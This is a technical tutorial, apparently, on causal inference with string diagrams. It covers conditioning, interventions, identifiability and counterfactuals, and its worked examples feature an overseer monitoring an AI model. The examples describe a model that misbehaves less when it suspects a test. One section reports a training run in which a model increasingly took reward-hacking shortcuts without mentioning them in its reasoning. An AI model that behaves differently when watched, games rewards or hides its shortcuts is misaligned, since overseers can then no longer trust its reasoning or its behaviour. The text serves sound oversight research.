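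1. Invert the channel from K to Y. The same joint distribution of K and Y can come from the marginal of Y, a copy dot and the inverted channel, which gives K=1 with probability 0.585 if Y=1 and 0.478 if Y=0.
2. The inverted channel now comes last before the output, so move it out through the top of the box.
3. Invert the monitor in the same way, and move its inversion out through the top as well.
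4. The box now contains only the marginal of M and a copy dot. Both readings have positive probability, 0.224 and 0.776, so replace the box with a plain wire.

The remaining wire runs from M through the inverted monitor to Y, then through the other inverted channel to K. Given a flag, the probability of an artificial-looking scenario is 0.823 × 0.585 + 0.177 × 0.478 = 0.566. This is only slightly higher than the prior of 0.5, because the model also misbehaves in natural-looking scenarios. Applying Bayes' rule directly to K and M gives the same number, but the diagram also shows that we can work backwards one box at a time.

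Step 4 would be a mistake if the readings included the severe alert with probability zero, because the box returns zero for that reading, whereas a plain wire would pass it on. The version of the rule for a channel inside the box requires every output to have positive probability for every input. A deterministic box with more than one possible output never satisfies this, so the functions of an SCM fail the condition and any full support has to come from the noise.

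Jacobs and colleagues apply the method to a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show how failures of parts combine into the failure of a system. Conditioning on one intermediate event gives a channel with two entries. If the event occurs, the system fails with probability 1/8, and if it doesn't, the system cannot fail. In a larger example, a medical network for diagnosing sick children, they derive a channel from two observations to the oxygen level in the lower body. Its six entries show that the second observation hardly matters. The chance of the lowest oxygen level is about 0.36 or 0.51 depending on the first observation, and the second changes it by less than 0.01.

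They checked these six entries against six separate queries in a standard software library. Ordinary Bayesian inference would find the same answers, but this method produces the entire channel at once, which can then be stored for later use. They did the rewriting by hand and leave automating it to future work.

### Continuous variables

The variables in all these examples take finitely many values. In practice, a monitor often produces a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the activations inside a network are also real numbers. The method of Jacobs and colleagues does not yet apply to such variables.

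The obstacle is cancellativity, a property their proofs use. It means that two boxes are equal if they give the same results when we use caps to compare their outputs with every possible value. This clearly holds for finite sets, where a distribution is a list of the probabilities of its values. But a continuous score has probability zero of being exactly 0.73, or any other number, so comparing it with an exact value gives zero whether the scores are spread evenly or bunched around the middle. The caps can't distinguish these two distributions, and the normalisation box has nothing to rescale.

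Conditionals can still exist for continuous variables. Di Lavore and colleagues point out that the category of standard Borel spaces, which covers the usual continuous variables, has both conditionals and comparators if its probabilities are allowed to add up to less than one. But one can't construct the conditional by comparing and rescaling. Jacobs and colleagues suggest developing the theory directly from the least conditional, the one without arbitrary entries, perhaps in partial Markov categories. Meanwhile, an overseer can sort scores into ranges such as "0.7 to 0.8" and use the finite method, but the answer then depends on the ranges. Even when a conditional for continuous variables exists, there may be no program that computes it.

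### Evidence that is itself uncertain

So far, the overseer has known exactly what the monitor reported. Now suppose the log is damaged, and a colleague who examines it says there was a flag and adds "80%". What the overseer should conclude depends on what the 80% describes.

It may describe the colleague's reliability, meaning that the colleague would report a flag with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.2 if there wasn't. The overseer then attaches an effect with the values 0.8 and 0.2 to M's wire and rescales, which is Pearl's update. The unscaled value is 0.205 × (0.90 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2) = 0.152 for misbehaviour and 0.795 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.183 for good behaviour. Rescaling gives a probability of misbehaviour of 0.45.

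The 80% may instead be the colleague's final degree of belief that there was a flag, after taking everything into account, including how rare flags are. The overseer then applies the inversion already computed to this distribution, an approach named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and gets 0.8 × 0.823 + 0.2 × 0.026, or about 0.66.

The two results differ because Pearl's update combines the report with the low prior probability of a flag, which leaves the probability of a flag at only 0.54. In the diagram, the same pair of numbers enters inside the normalisation box for Pearl and outside it for Jeffrey. Lorenz and Tull prove that exact evidence, a state fixing a single value, can be moved across the edge of the box without changing the result, so the two updates agree when the overseer can read the log.

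Pearl's update also raises the probability of such a report, from 0.33 before the update to 0.52 under the updated distribution of M. Di Lavore and colleagues prove a general version of this result under suitable assumptions, using a diagrammatic counterpart of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Jeffrey's update relies on the inversion still being correct. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the runs in a new batch. With the old inversion, Jeffrey's update gives a misbehaviour rate of 66%. But if the monitor works as before, it would flag 80% of runs only if the model misbehaved in 88% of them. The two figures differ because the overseer calculated the inversion for a misbehaviour rate of 20.5%, which doesn't apply to this batch.

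### When an inversion goes out of date

The prior had changed in that batch. The forward channel, from behaviour to evidence, can change too. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, and overseers read the reasoning partly to detect them.

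Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

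In the diagram, the box from taking a shortcut to mentioning it has changed. To see how this affects the inversion, suppose the model initially takes a shortcut in 10% of runs and never mentions one it didn't take. At the start, a run whose reasoning mentions no shortcut contains one with probability 0.0112/0.9112, or about 1.2%. If shortcuts then become 26% more common, this probability rises to 5.0% by the end. Most of the increase comes from the changed box, since the probability would still have risen to 3.9% if shortcuts had not become more common. An overseer who kept using the old inversion would underestimate the risk of a shortcut in a run that mentions none by a factor of four.

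Counting mentions would also mislead the overseer. With these numbers, the share of runs that mention a shortcut falls from 8.9% to 8.0%. An overseer who assumed the old channel still held would infer that shortcuts had fallen from 10% of runs to 9%, when they had actually risen to 12.6%. The overseer can't correct this mistake from the count alone, because the count depends on both how often the model takes shortcuts and how often it mentions them. Google could separate the two because it also examined the solutions, which contain evidence of shortcuts whether or not the model mentions them.

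## Interventions as changes to a diagram

An intervention deliberately changes a box in a diagram, whereas Google's misplaced penalty changed one by accident. To intervene, we replace the box and calculate the probabilities from the new diagram. Conditioning leaves every box in place, and we work out what the evidence implies.

### Cutting out a box

To carry out do(T=0) in the test example, we remove the box that determines whether the model takes the scenario to be a test. We replace it with a state that gives 0 with certainty. The branch of K's wire that entered the box now ends in a discard, and the rest of the diagram is unchanged.

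The new state is deterministic, so we can slide it through the dot above it and give each branch its own 0. One goes to the top of the diagram and the other enters the box for misbehaviour. The remaining variables then have the distribution

P(K, Y, M | do(T=0)) = P(K) × P(Y | K, T=0) × P(M | Y)

This is the original product of four channels without the channel for T. Causal theorists call it the truncated factorisation. Summing over K and M gives the probability of misbehaviour, which we can compare with the conditional probability from before:

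| | Seeing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| T=1 | 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13 | 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| T=0 | 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28 | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40 |

The two columns use the same misbehaviour rates and differ only in how they weight artificial-looking and natural-looking scenarios. When the model suspects nothing, the scenario looks natural 80% of the time, and natural-looking scenarios contain weaker temptations. The unsuspecting model therefore misbehaves less often in the logs than it would if we removed its suspicion everywhere. Suspicion lowers misbehaviour by 30 percentage points, but the difference in the logs is only 15 because K is a confounder, a common cause of the two variables we are comparing.

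Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, use a slightly different operation called a cut, which replaces the box with a uniform distribution instead of a fixed value, as a randomised trial would. The cut is a functor on the syntax, so it is defined before anyone assigns probabilities. It changes one labelled box and leaves the others unchanged. Lorenz and Tull show that conditioning on T=0 after a cut gives the same result as do(T=0). So an overseer who could set T by tossing a coin for each run would only have to count the runs with misbehaviour in each group, and would find 10% in one and 40% in the other.

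Both operations assume that we can change one mechanism without disturbing the others. Lorenz and Tull note that this holds by definition in the formalism but is an assumption in practice, known as the autonomy of mechanisms. The assumption can fail when we intervene on a network's activations, because the intervention may garble the model's writing as well as change its beliefs.

### Leaving the wire open

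We can also remove the box for T and put nothing in its place, so that T's wire becomes an input to the diagram. Lorenz and Tull call the result an open causal model. If we keep only Y as an output, the open model is a channel from T to Y:

```
         T=1    T=0
  Y=1    0.10   0.40
  Y=0    0.90   0.60
```

This channel is P(Y | do(T)), the causal effect of T on Y, with the value of T left open. Supplying a value for T performs the do-intervention.

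Open models can be joined like any other boxes. Attaching the monitor to this one shows that the monitor would flag 13.5% of runs if the AI always suspected a test and 39% if it never did. An overseer who later buys a better monitor can keep the channel above and recalculate only the last step.

Opening the diagram at different wires gives different channels. The 40% still includes the artificial-looking scenarios. An overseer interested only in natural-looking ones would open the diagram at K and set K=0, which gives 17%. Opening both wires and setting both to 0 gives 20%.

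### Soft and conditional interventions

Real interventions rarely fix a variable completely. Lorenz and Tull therefore allow any replacement of mechanisms that keeps the same variables and doesn't create a loop of arrows. Interventions that alter a mechanism without fixing its output are called soft, and those that depend on other variables are called conditional. Here are some changes an overseer might make to the box for T:

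| Change | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.205 |
| Remove suspicion in three-quarters of the runs where it arises | 0.351 |
| Make T=0 in 90% of runs and T=1 in the rest, whatever the scenario | 0.370 |
| Make T=0 if the scenario looks artificial, and keep the old box otherwise | 0.385 |
| Make T=0 always | 0.400 |

The first of these changes keeps the old box and adds a new box above it to modify its output. The 90% change replaces the old box with a probability distribution. We can't slide this distribution through the dot, because both branches must carry the same value of T. The logged value of T therefore still carries information about Y, unlike after a do-intervention.

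The change for artificial-looking scenarios is a conditional intervention. It uses K, which was already an input to the old box, but conditional interventions can also add an arrow to the graph. In Lorenz and Tull's health policy example, a measure gives everyone up to the age of 21 a 90% chance of not smoking and leaves older people unaffected. Age influences smoking only through background conditions such as education in their original model, but the measure makes age a direct cause of smoking.

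### Predicting an intervention from logs

The calculations above use the contents of every box. An overseer usually has only a graph and some logs, and wants to know what would happen under an intervention nobody has tried. The overseer can work this out from the graph and logs if the effect is identifiable.

Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for removing "do" from an expression. In *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus*, Yin and Zhang (2022) derive a simpler version from string diagrams. Their rules concern two kinds of route through the graph. A forward route from Z to Y follows the arrows from Z to Y. A backward route either follows the arrows from Y to Z, or starts at a common cause and follows the arrows to both Z and Y. If Z or Y is a group of variables, routes that pass through another member of the group don't count.

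| Rule | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore an action | X blocks every forward route from Z to Y | P(Y \| do(X), do(Z)) = P(Y \| do(X)) |
| Exchange an action for an observation | X blocks every backward route from Z to Y | P(Y \| do(X), do(Z)) = P(Y \| do(X), Z) |
| Ignore an observation | X blocks both kinds of route | P(Y \| do(X), Z) = P(Y \| do(X)) |

Suppose the overseer's logs contain K, T and Y. The rules then give the effect of T on Y as follows.

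1. By ordinary probability, P(Y | do(T)) is the sum over k of P(k | do(T)) × P(Y | do(T), k).
2. T has no forward route to K, so P(k | do(T)) = P(k).
3. K has no causes, and so no backward route to Y. We can exchange observing K for setting it, which turns the other factor into P(Y | do(T), do(k)).
4. Now treat T and K as a group. The only backward route from T to Y goes through K, which belongs to the group, so it doesn't count. We can exchange both actions for observations and get P(Y | T, k).

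The result is the sum over k of P(k) × P(Y | T, k). An overseer can estimate both factors from the logs, and they give the 10% and 40% found above.

Yin and Zhang prove that their conditions are necessary and sufficient in the free Markov category of the graph, where boxes have labels but no contents. The conclusions carry over to every model of the graph, whether it uses probabilities, functions or relations, although a particular model may happen to satisfy further equations. In the free category, a box can connect one variable to another only if the first is an ancestor of the second in the graph. There is no Bayesian inversion, which is why Yin and Zhang call the first two rules the "causal core" of the calculus.

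Pearl's rules are more general, because they allow extra observed variables on both sides of each equation. Yin and Zhang show that their version is just as strong once we add the ordinary laws of probability, provided that all the probabilities are positive. Their version doesn't specify which rule to apply next, so the overseer still has to do some searching to find a derivation.

If the logs don't contain K, no derivation exists. The overseer sees only that the model suspects a test in half of the runs and misbehaves in 13% of those and 28% of the others. At least three models with the same graph fit these figures:

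| Model | do(T=1) | do(T=0) |
|---|---|---|
| The test example | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| K affects neither T nor Y | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| K determines T completely, and only K affects Y | 0.205 | 0.205 |

Suspicion might therefore lower misbehaviour by 30 points, by 15 or not at all. More logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the three models make the same predictions about everything the overseer can observe.

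### Smoking, tar and cancer

A hidden confounder doesn't always make an effect unidentifiable. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi illustrate this with a dispute between a scientist and a tobacco company, adapted from Pearl. The scientist finds that smokers get cancer much more often than non-smokers. The company replies that some hidden factor, such as a person's genes, may cause people both to smoke and to get cancer. The scientist then measures the tar in people's lungs. The new diagram assumes that smoking can cause cancer only through tar, and that genes affect tar only through smoking. The invented data are:

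| | Tar, cancer | Tar, no cancer | No tar, cancer | No tar, no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Non-smokers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Cancer occurs in 0.25/0.37 = 67.6% of smokers and 0.12/0.63 = 19.0% of non-smokers. To find the effect of smoking, we cut out its box and leave its wire open. The cut diagram contains the distribution of genes and the box that turns genes and tar into cancer, neither of which we can observe. Jacobs, Széles and Stein express the diagram in terms of things we can observe.

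1. Condition tar on smoking. Nothing confounds these two, so the result is the tar box itself. It gives tar to 59.5% of smokers and 4.8% of non-smokers.
2. Condition cancer on smoking and tar. The cancer rate is 90.9% for smokers with tar, 33.3% for smokers without it, 66.7% for non-smokers with tar and 16.7% for non-smokers without it. In the diagram, this channel consists of two boxes. The first is the Bayesian inversion of the smoking box, which infers a person's genes from whether they smoke. The second is the hidden cancer box.
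3. Replace the distribution of genes with a detour: draw genes at random, generate smoking from them, and infer the genes back from smoking. By the definition of Bayesian inversion, this gives the same distribution of genes as before.
4. The detour ends with the inverted smoking box, which now feeds into the cancer box. Together they are the channel from step 2. The rest of the detour is the overall distribution of smoking, with 37% smokers.

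Every part of the diagram is now observable, and it corresponds to the formula

P(cancer | do(s)) = Σ_t P(t | s) × Σ_s′ P(s′) × P(cancer | s′, t)

Smoking appears twice because we use it in two ways. We impose the value s, which affects only tar. We also draw a fresh value, s′, from the population and use it only as evidence about genes.

The inner sum gives a cancer rate of 0.37 × 0.909 + 0.63 × 0.667 = 0.756 if everyone had tar, and 0.228 if nobody did. Weighting these by how often smokers and non-smokers have tar gives 0.542 if everyone smoked and 0.253 if nobody did. Smoking raises the cancer rate by 29 percentage points in this population, compared with a raw difference of 49. The confounder exaggerates the effect here, whereas in the test example it hid part of it. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi note that other data with an equally strong raw correlation could lead to the conclusion that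 smoking has no effect, or even prevents cancer.

### Comb disintegration

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi originally found these numbers by another method. They divide the diagram into the tar box and the rest, which is a comb, a diagram with a gap in the middle. The comb produces a value for smoking, then takes in a value for tar, then produces a value for cancer. Formally, if we discard the comb's cancer output, the tar input makes no difference, so tar can't affect smoking, which comes earlier.

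They prove that a joint distribution of three variables with full support splits in exactly one way into a comb and a channel that fills its gap, a result called comb disintegration. To find the comb, we divide each entry in the table by the probability of that tar value given that smoking value. For smokers with tar and cancer, this is 0.20/0.595 = 0.336. For non-smokers with tar and cancer, it is 0.02/0.048 = 0.42. The two add up to 0.756, the cancer rate if everyone had tar. We then cut the wire from the comb's smoking output to the tar box and feed in whichever smoking value we want to impose.

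Feeding tar back into the comb requires wires that bend, so this method uses a larger category than the one containing the model. The version by Jacobs, Széles and Stein doesn't need the larger category for combs.

Lorenz and Tull point out that we can also use the comb to predict the effects of soft interventions. Suppose a programme persuades half of would-be smokers not to smoke. We put a box for the programme between the comb's smoking output and the tar box. The overall cancer rate falls from 37% to 31%. The people persuaded not to smoke still get cancer at a rate of 36%, compared with 25% for the whole population if nobody smoked, because they still have the genes that inclined them to smoke.

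Full support matters because we can't divide by zero. Suppose all smokers had tar in their lungs and no non-smokers did, so that the tar box is a plain wire. Jacobs, Széles and Stein point out that we then can't extract the channel from smoking and tar to cancer. There are no smokers without tar, so we have no data on how often they would get cancer. Measuring tar has added no information, and the company's objection stands. The entire difference between 67.6% and 19.0% might be due to smoking, or it might be due to genes, in which case 37% of people would get cancer whether everyone smoked or nobody did.

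An overseer faces the same problem when using an intermediate step in a neural network in the role of tar. If the network computes that step as a fixed function of T, some combinations of T and the step never occur. The step must vary even when T is held fixed, and the source of that variation must be independent of the hidden confounder.

### Effects the comb theorem does not cover

The comb method works on any diagram in which no chain of hidden common causes connects the intervened variable to anything it directly affects. Jin Tian and Pearl had already stated this condition for graphs. In the smoking example, genes connect smoking to cancer, but smoking directly affects only tar, so the condition holds. In the test example with K missing from the logs, K connects T to Y, which T affects directly, so the condition fails.

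Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi thought their theorem slightly more general than Tian and Pearl's, because it allows hidden variables to have causes of their own. Lorenz and Tull point out that it is not more general, since Thomas Richardson and colleagues had shown that we can always treat hidden variables as having no causes without changing which effects are identifiable.

Tian and Pearl's condition determines whether we can identify one intervened variable's effect on all the other observed variables together. An overseer may need only its effect on some of them, which can be identifiable even when the condition fails. Lorenz and Tull work through an example from a paper by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, with five observed variables. When they discard the outputs they don't need, the diagram splits into two unconnected parts. They can read one directly from the data and obtain the other by comb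 disintegration.

Shpitser and Pearl have a complete test for the general problem, and an algorithm that finds the answer whenever there is one. The test checks the graph for a structure called a hedge, and the effect is identifiable if there is none. Lorenz and Tull wrote in 2023 that no single form of diagram seems to correspond to the absence of a hedge. They suggest that a test based on surgery might exist, like the one that cuts wires to find independences, but leave it to future work. For a complicated graph, then, an overseer would do better to run Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm than to search for a derivation in diagrams.

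### Conditioning after an intervention

Lorenz and Tull also found a gap in some published examples of identifiable effects. The gap appears when someone intervenes on one variable and then conditions on another.

Suppose an overseer's logs record whether each prompt carried a safety warning, whether the model refused the task and whether a supervisor received an alert. Warnings may cause refusals, and refusals may trigger alerts. The danger of the task, which nobody recorded, may affect both the warning and the refusal. The overseer asks how often a refusal would lead to an alert if no prompt carried a warning. The graph of these effects has the same shape as an example from Shpitser and Pearl. Their answer would be the share of logged refusals that led to alerts, because a warning affects alerts only through refusals.

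But suppose that warnings and refusals always occur together in the logs. The model may refuse because the task is dangerous, in which case it would still refuse without the warnings and the published answer is correct. Or it may refuse only because of the warning, in which case there would be no refusals without warnings, and the share of refusals that lead to alerts would be undefined. The logs are the same in both cases, so strictly speaking the effect is not identifiable.

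In the diagram, this appears as a normalisation box around a single number, the probability of a refusal when no prompt carries a warning. Rescaling leaves zero unchanged, so we can erase the box only if we know that the number is positive, and here that depends on the task's hidden danger. Conventional notation has no symbol for this step, so it is easy to miss.

Lorenz and Tull find the same gap in an example by Correa and Bareinboim, who predict the result of one soft intervention partly from data on another. The published formula holds only if two numbers are positive, but we can check only one of them from the data because the other depends on a hidden common cause. In the example with warnings, the gap closes if the logs contain even a few refusals of prompts without a warning, since the model would still refuse in those cases after the intervention.

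## Counterfactuals as parallel worlds with shared noise

In the test example, setting T to 0 gives a 40% chance of misbehaviour in a new run, whatever happened in earlier ones. To ask what would have happened in a run that is already over, we need two worlds: the actual one, in which the model suspected a test and behaved well, and a hypothetical one, in which it suspected nothing. What we know about the first has to change what we expect in the second. An SCM allows this because both worlds share the same exogenous noise.

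Han and colleagues give the example of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits using one gate for the sum and one for the carry. A technician turns on only one input. The sum output should come on, but both outputs stay off. The counterfactual question is whether the circuit would have worked with both inputs on. The technician knows that the sum gate is faulty, and since switching an input doesn't repair a gate, the imagined circuit has the same fault. A calculation that only set both inputs to 1 would use the average fault rate of such circuits and ignore what the technician saw.

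The replays of Mythos 5 lacked this link, because each of them drew fresh randomness.

### Pearl's three steps in one diagram

Lorenz and Tull introduce their diagram with the example of Mary, who took no aspirin last night and woke up with a headache. Would she still have woken up with a headache if she had taken an aspirin? Let X=1 if Mary takes an aspirin and Y=1 if she has a headache. X is a function of its noise U_X, and Y is a function f_Y of X and its own noise U_Y. If we knew that U_Y had the value b, the answer would be f_Y(1, b). We don't know it, so we draw the following diagram.

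1. Draw the noise once, at the bottom, and the functions twice, side by side. Each noise wire splits at a dot and feeds both copies.
2. In the left copy, the actual world, attach effects for the facts X=0 and Y=1.
3. In the right copy, replace the function for X with the fixed value 1.
4. Leave the right copy's Y wire open, and draw a normalisation box around everything below its end.

Pearl's usual recipe has three steps. Abduction updates the noise distribution given the facts, intervention changes the model, and prediction runs the changed model on the updated noise. In the diagram, the effects and the normalisation box carry out the abduction, the replaced function is the intervention, and the open wire gives the prediction.

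Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people would wake up with a headache with or without an aspirin, 30% only without one, and 60% in neither case. These shares are an assumption about the noise, and others could fit the same data. An intervention that gives everyone an aspirin leaves 10% with a headache. But Mary had a headache, so she isn't in the 60%, and the chance that she would still have had one with an aspirin is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

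The drawing is based on the twin network, a graph that Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed in 1994. It has two copies of every variable that has causes, and the copies share the variables that have none. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes a version for ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic programs, that duplicates a program's rules and shares its external facts. Lorenz and Tull point out that a twin network shows only which variables depend on which. The string diagram also shows that the two copies use the same functions, and it includes the conditioning, which users of twin networks do separately.

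### The two definitions

Any SCM splits into the noise distributions side by side, called L, and the deterministic rest of the model, called F, which takes the noise as input. Lorenz and Tull then define the following.

- **Parallel-worlds model.** For each world j from 1 to k, choose an intervention σ_j on F that leaves it deterministic. The parallel-worlds model consists of σ₁(F), …, σ_k(F) side by side, all fed by copies of the same noise from L.
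- **Counterfactual.** Take a parallel-worlds model in which every σ_j is a do-intervention, possibly an empty one. Divide the output variables of each world j into three groups: C_j, to which we attach effects for particular values; D_j, which we discard; and E_j, whose wires we leave open. Put a normalisation box around the whole, with only the open wires coming out. The resulting state is a counterfactual if there are two different worlds j and j′ for which C_j and E_j′ are both non-empty.

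The last condition requires evidence in one world and a question in another. Without evidence, the worlds are still correlated, but the probabilities in each are just those its own intervention produces. Setting T to 0 in one world can't change the probabilities in another. Lorenz and Tull therefore object to describing counterfactuals as "what if" questions. An experiment can in principle answer "what if I set X to x?", but no experiment can both give Mary an aspirin and withhold it on the same night.

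The overseer's question about a clean run fits the definition with two worlds. In the actual world, we make no intervention, attach effects for T=1 and Y=0, and discard K and M. In the other world, we set T to 0, leave Y open and discard the rest.

The definition also allows more than two worlds, with evidence in any of them. If the evidence is impossible, the state is zero. For example, the scenario can't look artificial in one of the overseer's worlds and natural in the other, because K doesn't depend on T and has the same noise in both. Attaching effects for K=1 in one world and K=0 in the other therefore gives zero.

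### A patient who went untreated

Jacobs and colleagues work through a medical example with two worlds, which Han and colleagues also use. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and doctors decide whom to treat partly by looking for high blood pressure. The model has four independent noise variables, each either 0 or 1:

| Noise | Probability of 1 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| U_r | 0.25 | The patient is resistant if U_r=1 |
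| U_z | 0.95 | A resistant patient has high blood pressure if U_z=1; other patients never do |
| U_x | 0.90 | If U_x=1, doctors treat the patient if blood pressure is high and not otherwise; if U_x=0, they do the opposite |
| U_y | 0.70 | Without treatment, a resistant patient survives if U_y=1, and any other patient survives if U_y=0 |

With treatment, resistant patients survive and all others die, so U_y makes no difference.

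If doctors treated everyone, 1/4 of patients would survive. If they treated no one, 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 2/5 would survive. The treatment does harm on average, but it would look beneficial in hospital records, where 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones do. Doctors mostly treat patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant.

Now take an untreated patient who died. Would this patient have survived with treatment? In the twinned diagram, the actual world has effects for no treatment and death, and the other world has treatment fixed at 1 and an open wire for survival. Fixing the treatment there makes blood pressure irrelevant, so its box disappears along with U_z and U_x. Only resistance and U_y still connect the two worlds. (Resistance affects both blood pressure and survival, so in Lorenz and Tull's terms it would be a hidden variable with noise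 of its own.)

The patient would have survived exactly if resistant, so we need the probability of resistance given the facts. Resistant patients go untreated with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and others with probability 0.9. This gives the following joint probabilities:

| | Untreated and died | Untreated and survived |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.0105 | 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.0245 |
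| Not resistant | 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.4725 | 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.2025 |

For the patient who died, the answer is 0.0105/0.483 = 1/46, or about 2%. Treatment would almost never have prevented such a death. For an untreated patient who survived, the answer is 0.0245/0.227 = 49/454, or about 11%, so treatment would have killed nearly nine in ten of these survivors.

Each fact we learn about the actual world changes the probabilities in the counterfactual one. Before we know anything about the patient, the chance of surviving with treatment is 25%. Learning that doctors did not treat the patient lowers it to 4.9%, because most untreated patients aren't resistant. Learning that the patient died lowers it further to 2.2%, while learning that the patient survived would instead raise it to 10.8%.

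Jacobs and colleagues follow the same order in their diagram. They invert the chain of boxes from resistance to treatment, remove a normalisation box with the rule for full support, and then invert the function for survival. The result is a channel that covers every possible patient:

| What happened | Chance of survival had the patient been treated |
|---|---|
| Treated and survived | 1 |
| Treated and died | 0 |
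| Untreated and survived | 49/454 |
| Untreated and died | 1/46 |

In the first two rows, the imagined treatment is the one the patient actually received. The noise is also the same, so the outcome has to be the same. A new patient given the treatment would survive with probability 1/4.

### Simplifying a query about three worlds

So far, we have assumed that we know all the functions and the distribution of the noise. In practice we rarely do, but we can still identify some counterfactuals from the causal graph and the results of experiments. Lorenz and Tull give two procedures for this. The first, simplify-cf, shrinks the diagram, and the second, id-cf, tries to express what remains in terms of experimental results.

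The main example comes from Shpitser and Pearl's *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012). A patient takes a low dose of drug X and some dose d of drug D. Drug X affects a symptom Y through a variable W, and drug D affects Y through another symptom Z. A hidden factor R influences both the patient's dose of X and symptom Y. We also know that Z takes the value z under dose d. How likely would symptom Y have been if the patient had taken a high dose of X?

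The query involves three worlds. World 1 has X set to high and an open wire for Y. World 2 is the actual world and has effects for the low dose of X and for dose d. World 3 has D set to d and an effect for Z=z. Together they contain sixteen functions, and simplify-cf reduces them as follows.

1. **Remove whatever leads only to a discard.** Nobody asks about W, Z or Y in world 2, so their functions go. In world 3 only the function for Z remains. Nine functions are left in total.
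2. **Use the evidence to fix values.** Where an effect sits on one branch of a dot, the other branches must carry the same value, so we can cut them off and feed them that value directly. There are no such dots yet in this example.
3. **Merge duplicates, working from causes to effects.** If two copies of a function have the same inputs, including the noise, we can run the function once and copy its output, because it is deterministic.
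   - The two copies of the function for R merge, and so do the two for D.
   - The merged D now has one branch with the effect for d and another that leads to Z in world 1. The effect fixes that branch at d.
   - Both copies of the function for Z now have d and the same noise as inputs, so they merge too. The effect for z then fixes the value that enters the function for Y.
4. **Absorb the noise.** Each remaining function appears once and has its noise to itself, so we can replace the pair with an ordinary channel.
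5. **Return the diagram.**

The order in step 3 matters because the two copies of Z can't merge until both have d as an input. Merging also prevents an easy mistake in judging independence from a graph of parallel worlds. Once we know Z in the actual world, learning D gives us no more information about Y in world 1, where Z has the same value. But before merging, the graph has separate nodes for the two Zs, and a path runs from D through the shared noise to Y in world 1 without passing through the Z we know. The standard test for independence therefore suggests a dependence that doesn't exist. Shpitser and Pearl warn about such duplicates, and *Teleporter Theory* (2024) describes a similar false dependence as a breakdown of twin networks. Shpitser and Pearl's make-cg procedure merges the graph's nodes, and Lorenz and Tull show how its output corresponds to that of simplify-cf.

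### Expressing the answer in terms of experiments

The second procedure, id-cf, takes the causal graph, the query, and the results of all possible do-interventions on the observed variables.

1. Draw the counterfactual for some SCM that fits the graph and the experiments. It doesn't matter which one.
2. Run simplify-cf on the contents of the normalisation box.
3. If any noise still feeds more than one copy of a function, return FAIL.
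4. Cut the diagram into fragments, keeping observed variables together if a chain of hidden common causes connects them. Within each fragment, check that every observed variable has the same value wherever it appears. If one doesn't, return FAIL. Otherwise, replace the fragment with the matching experimental result.
5. Put the normalisation box back and return the answer.

In the drug example, R connects X and Y, so their channels form one fragment with R's. W, D and Z form a fragment each. The dose of X is low in the first fragment, because the patient chose it, and high in the fragment for W, because we set it. The two values never meet, so id-cf can replace all four fragments. The fragments for D and Z have become plain numbers, which cancel in the normalisation if they are positive. The answer is

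P(Y_high | X=low, D=d, Z_d=z) = Σ_w P(w | do(X=high)) × P(Y, X=low | do(w, z)) / P(X=low)

where Y_high is Y with X set to high and Z_d is Z with D set to d.

We can estimate the first factor by giving people the high dose and recording W. For the second, we let people choose their dose of X, record it, and then set W and Z. Their choice is evidence about R, as smoking was evidence about genes in the tar example. Suppose the high dose produces W=1 in 30% of people. Suppose also that, with Z held at z, the symptom appears in 50% of people who chose the low dose when W=1 and in 20% when W=0. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 29%. We can calculate this without knowing the functions or having seen this patient on a high dose.

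### When a noise wire remains

For the overseer's question about a clean run, however, id-cf returns FAIL at step 3. The two copies of K merge, and the function for T appears only once, because the second world replaces it with 0. But the function for Y appears in both worlds, with T=1 in one and T=0 in the other. These copies have different inputs, so they can't merge, and the noise for Y still splits and feeds both. Experiments reveal only the channel for Y, which combines the function with its noise, but the answer depends on which function and noise make up that channel. The question about Mary's headache fails for the same reason, which is why that example needed an assumption about three kinds of people.

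Suppose the overseer ignores whether the model behaved well and asks how often, in runs where it suspected a test, it would have misbehaved without that suspicion. Y in the actual world is now simply discarded, so its function disappears and all the noise can be absorbed. The answer is Σ_k P(k | T=1) × P(Y=1 | k, T=0), or 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 52%. This is higher than the 40% for all runs because suspicious runs more often involve artificial-looking scenarios with strong temptations. The overseer still can't say how likely misbehavior would have been in the suspicious runs where the model behaved well.

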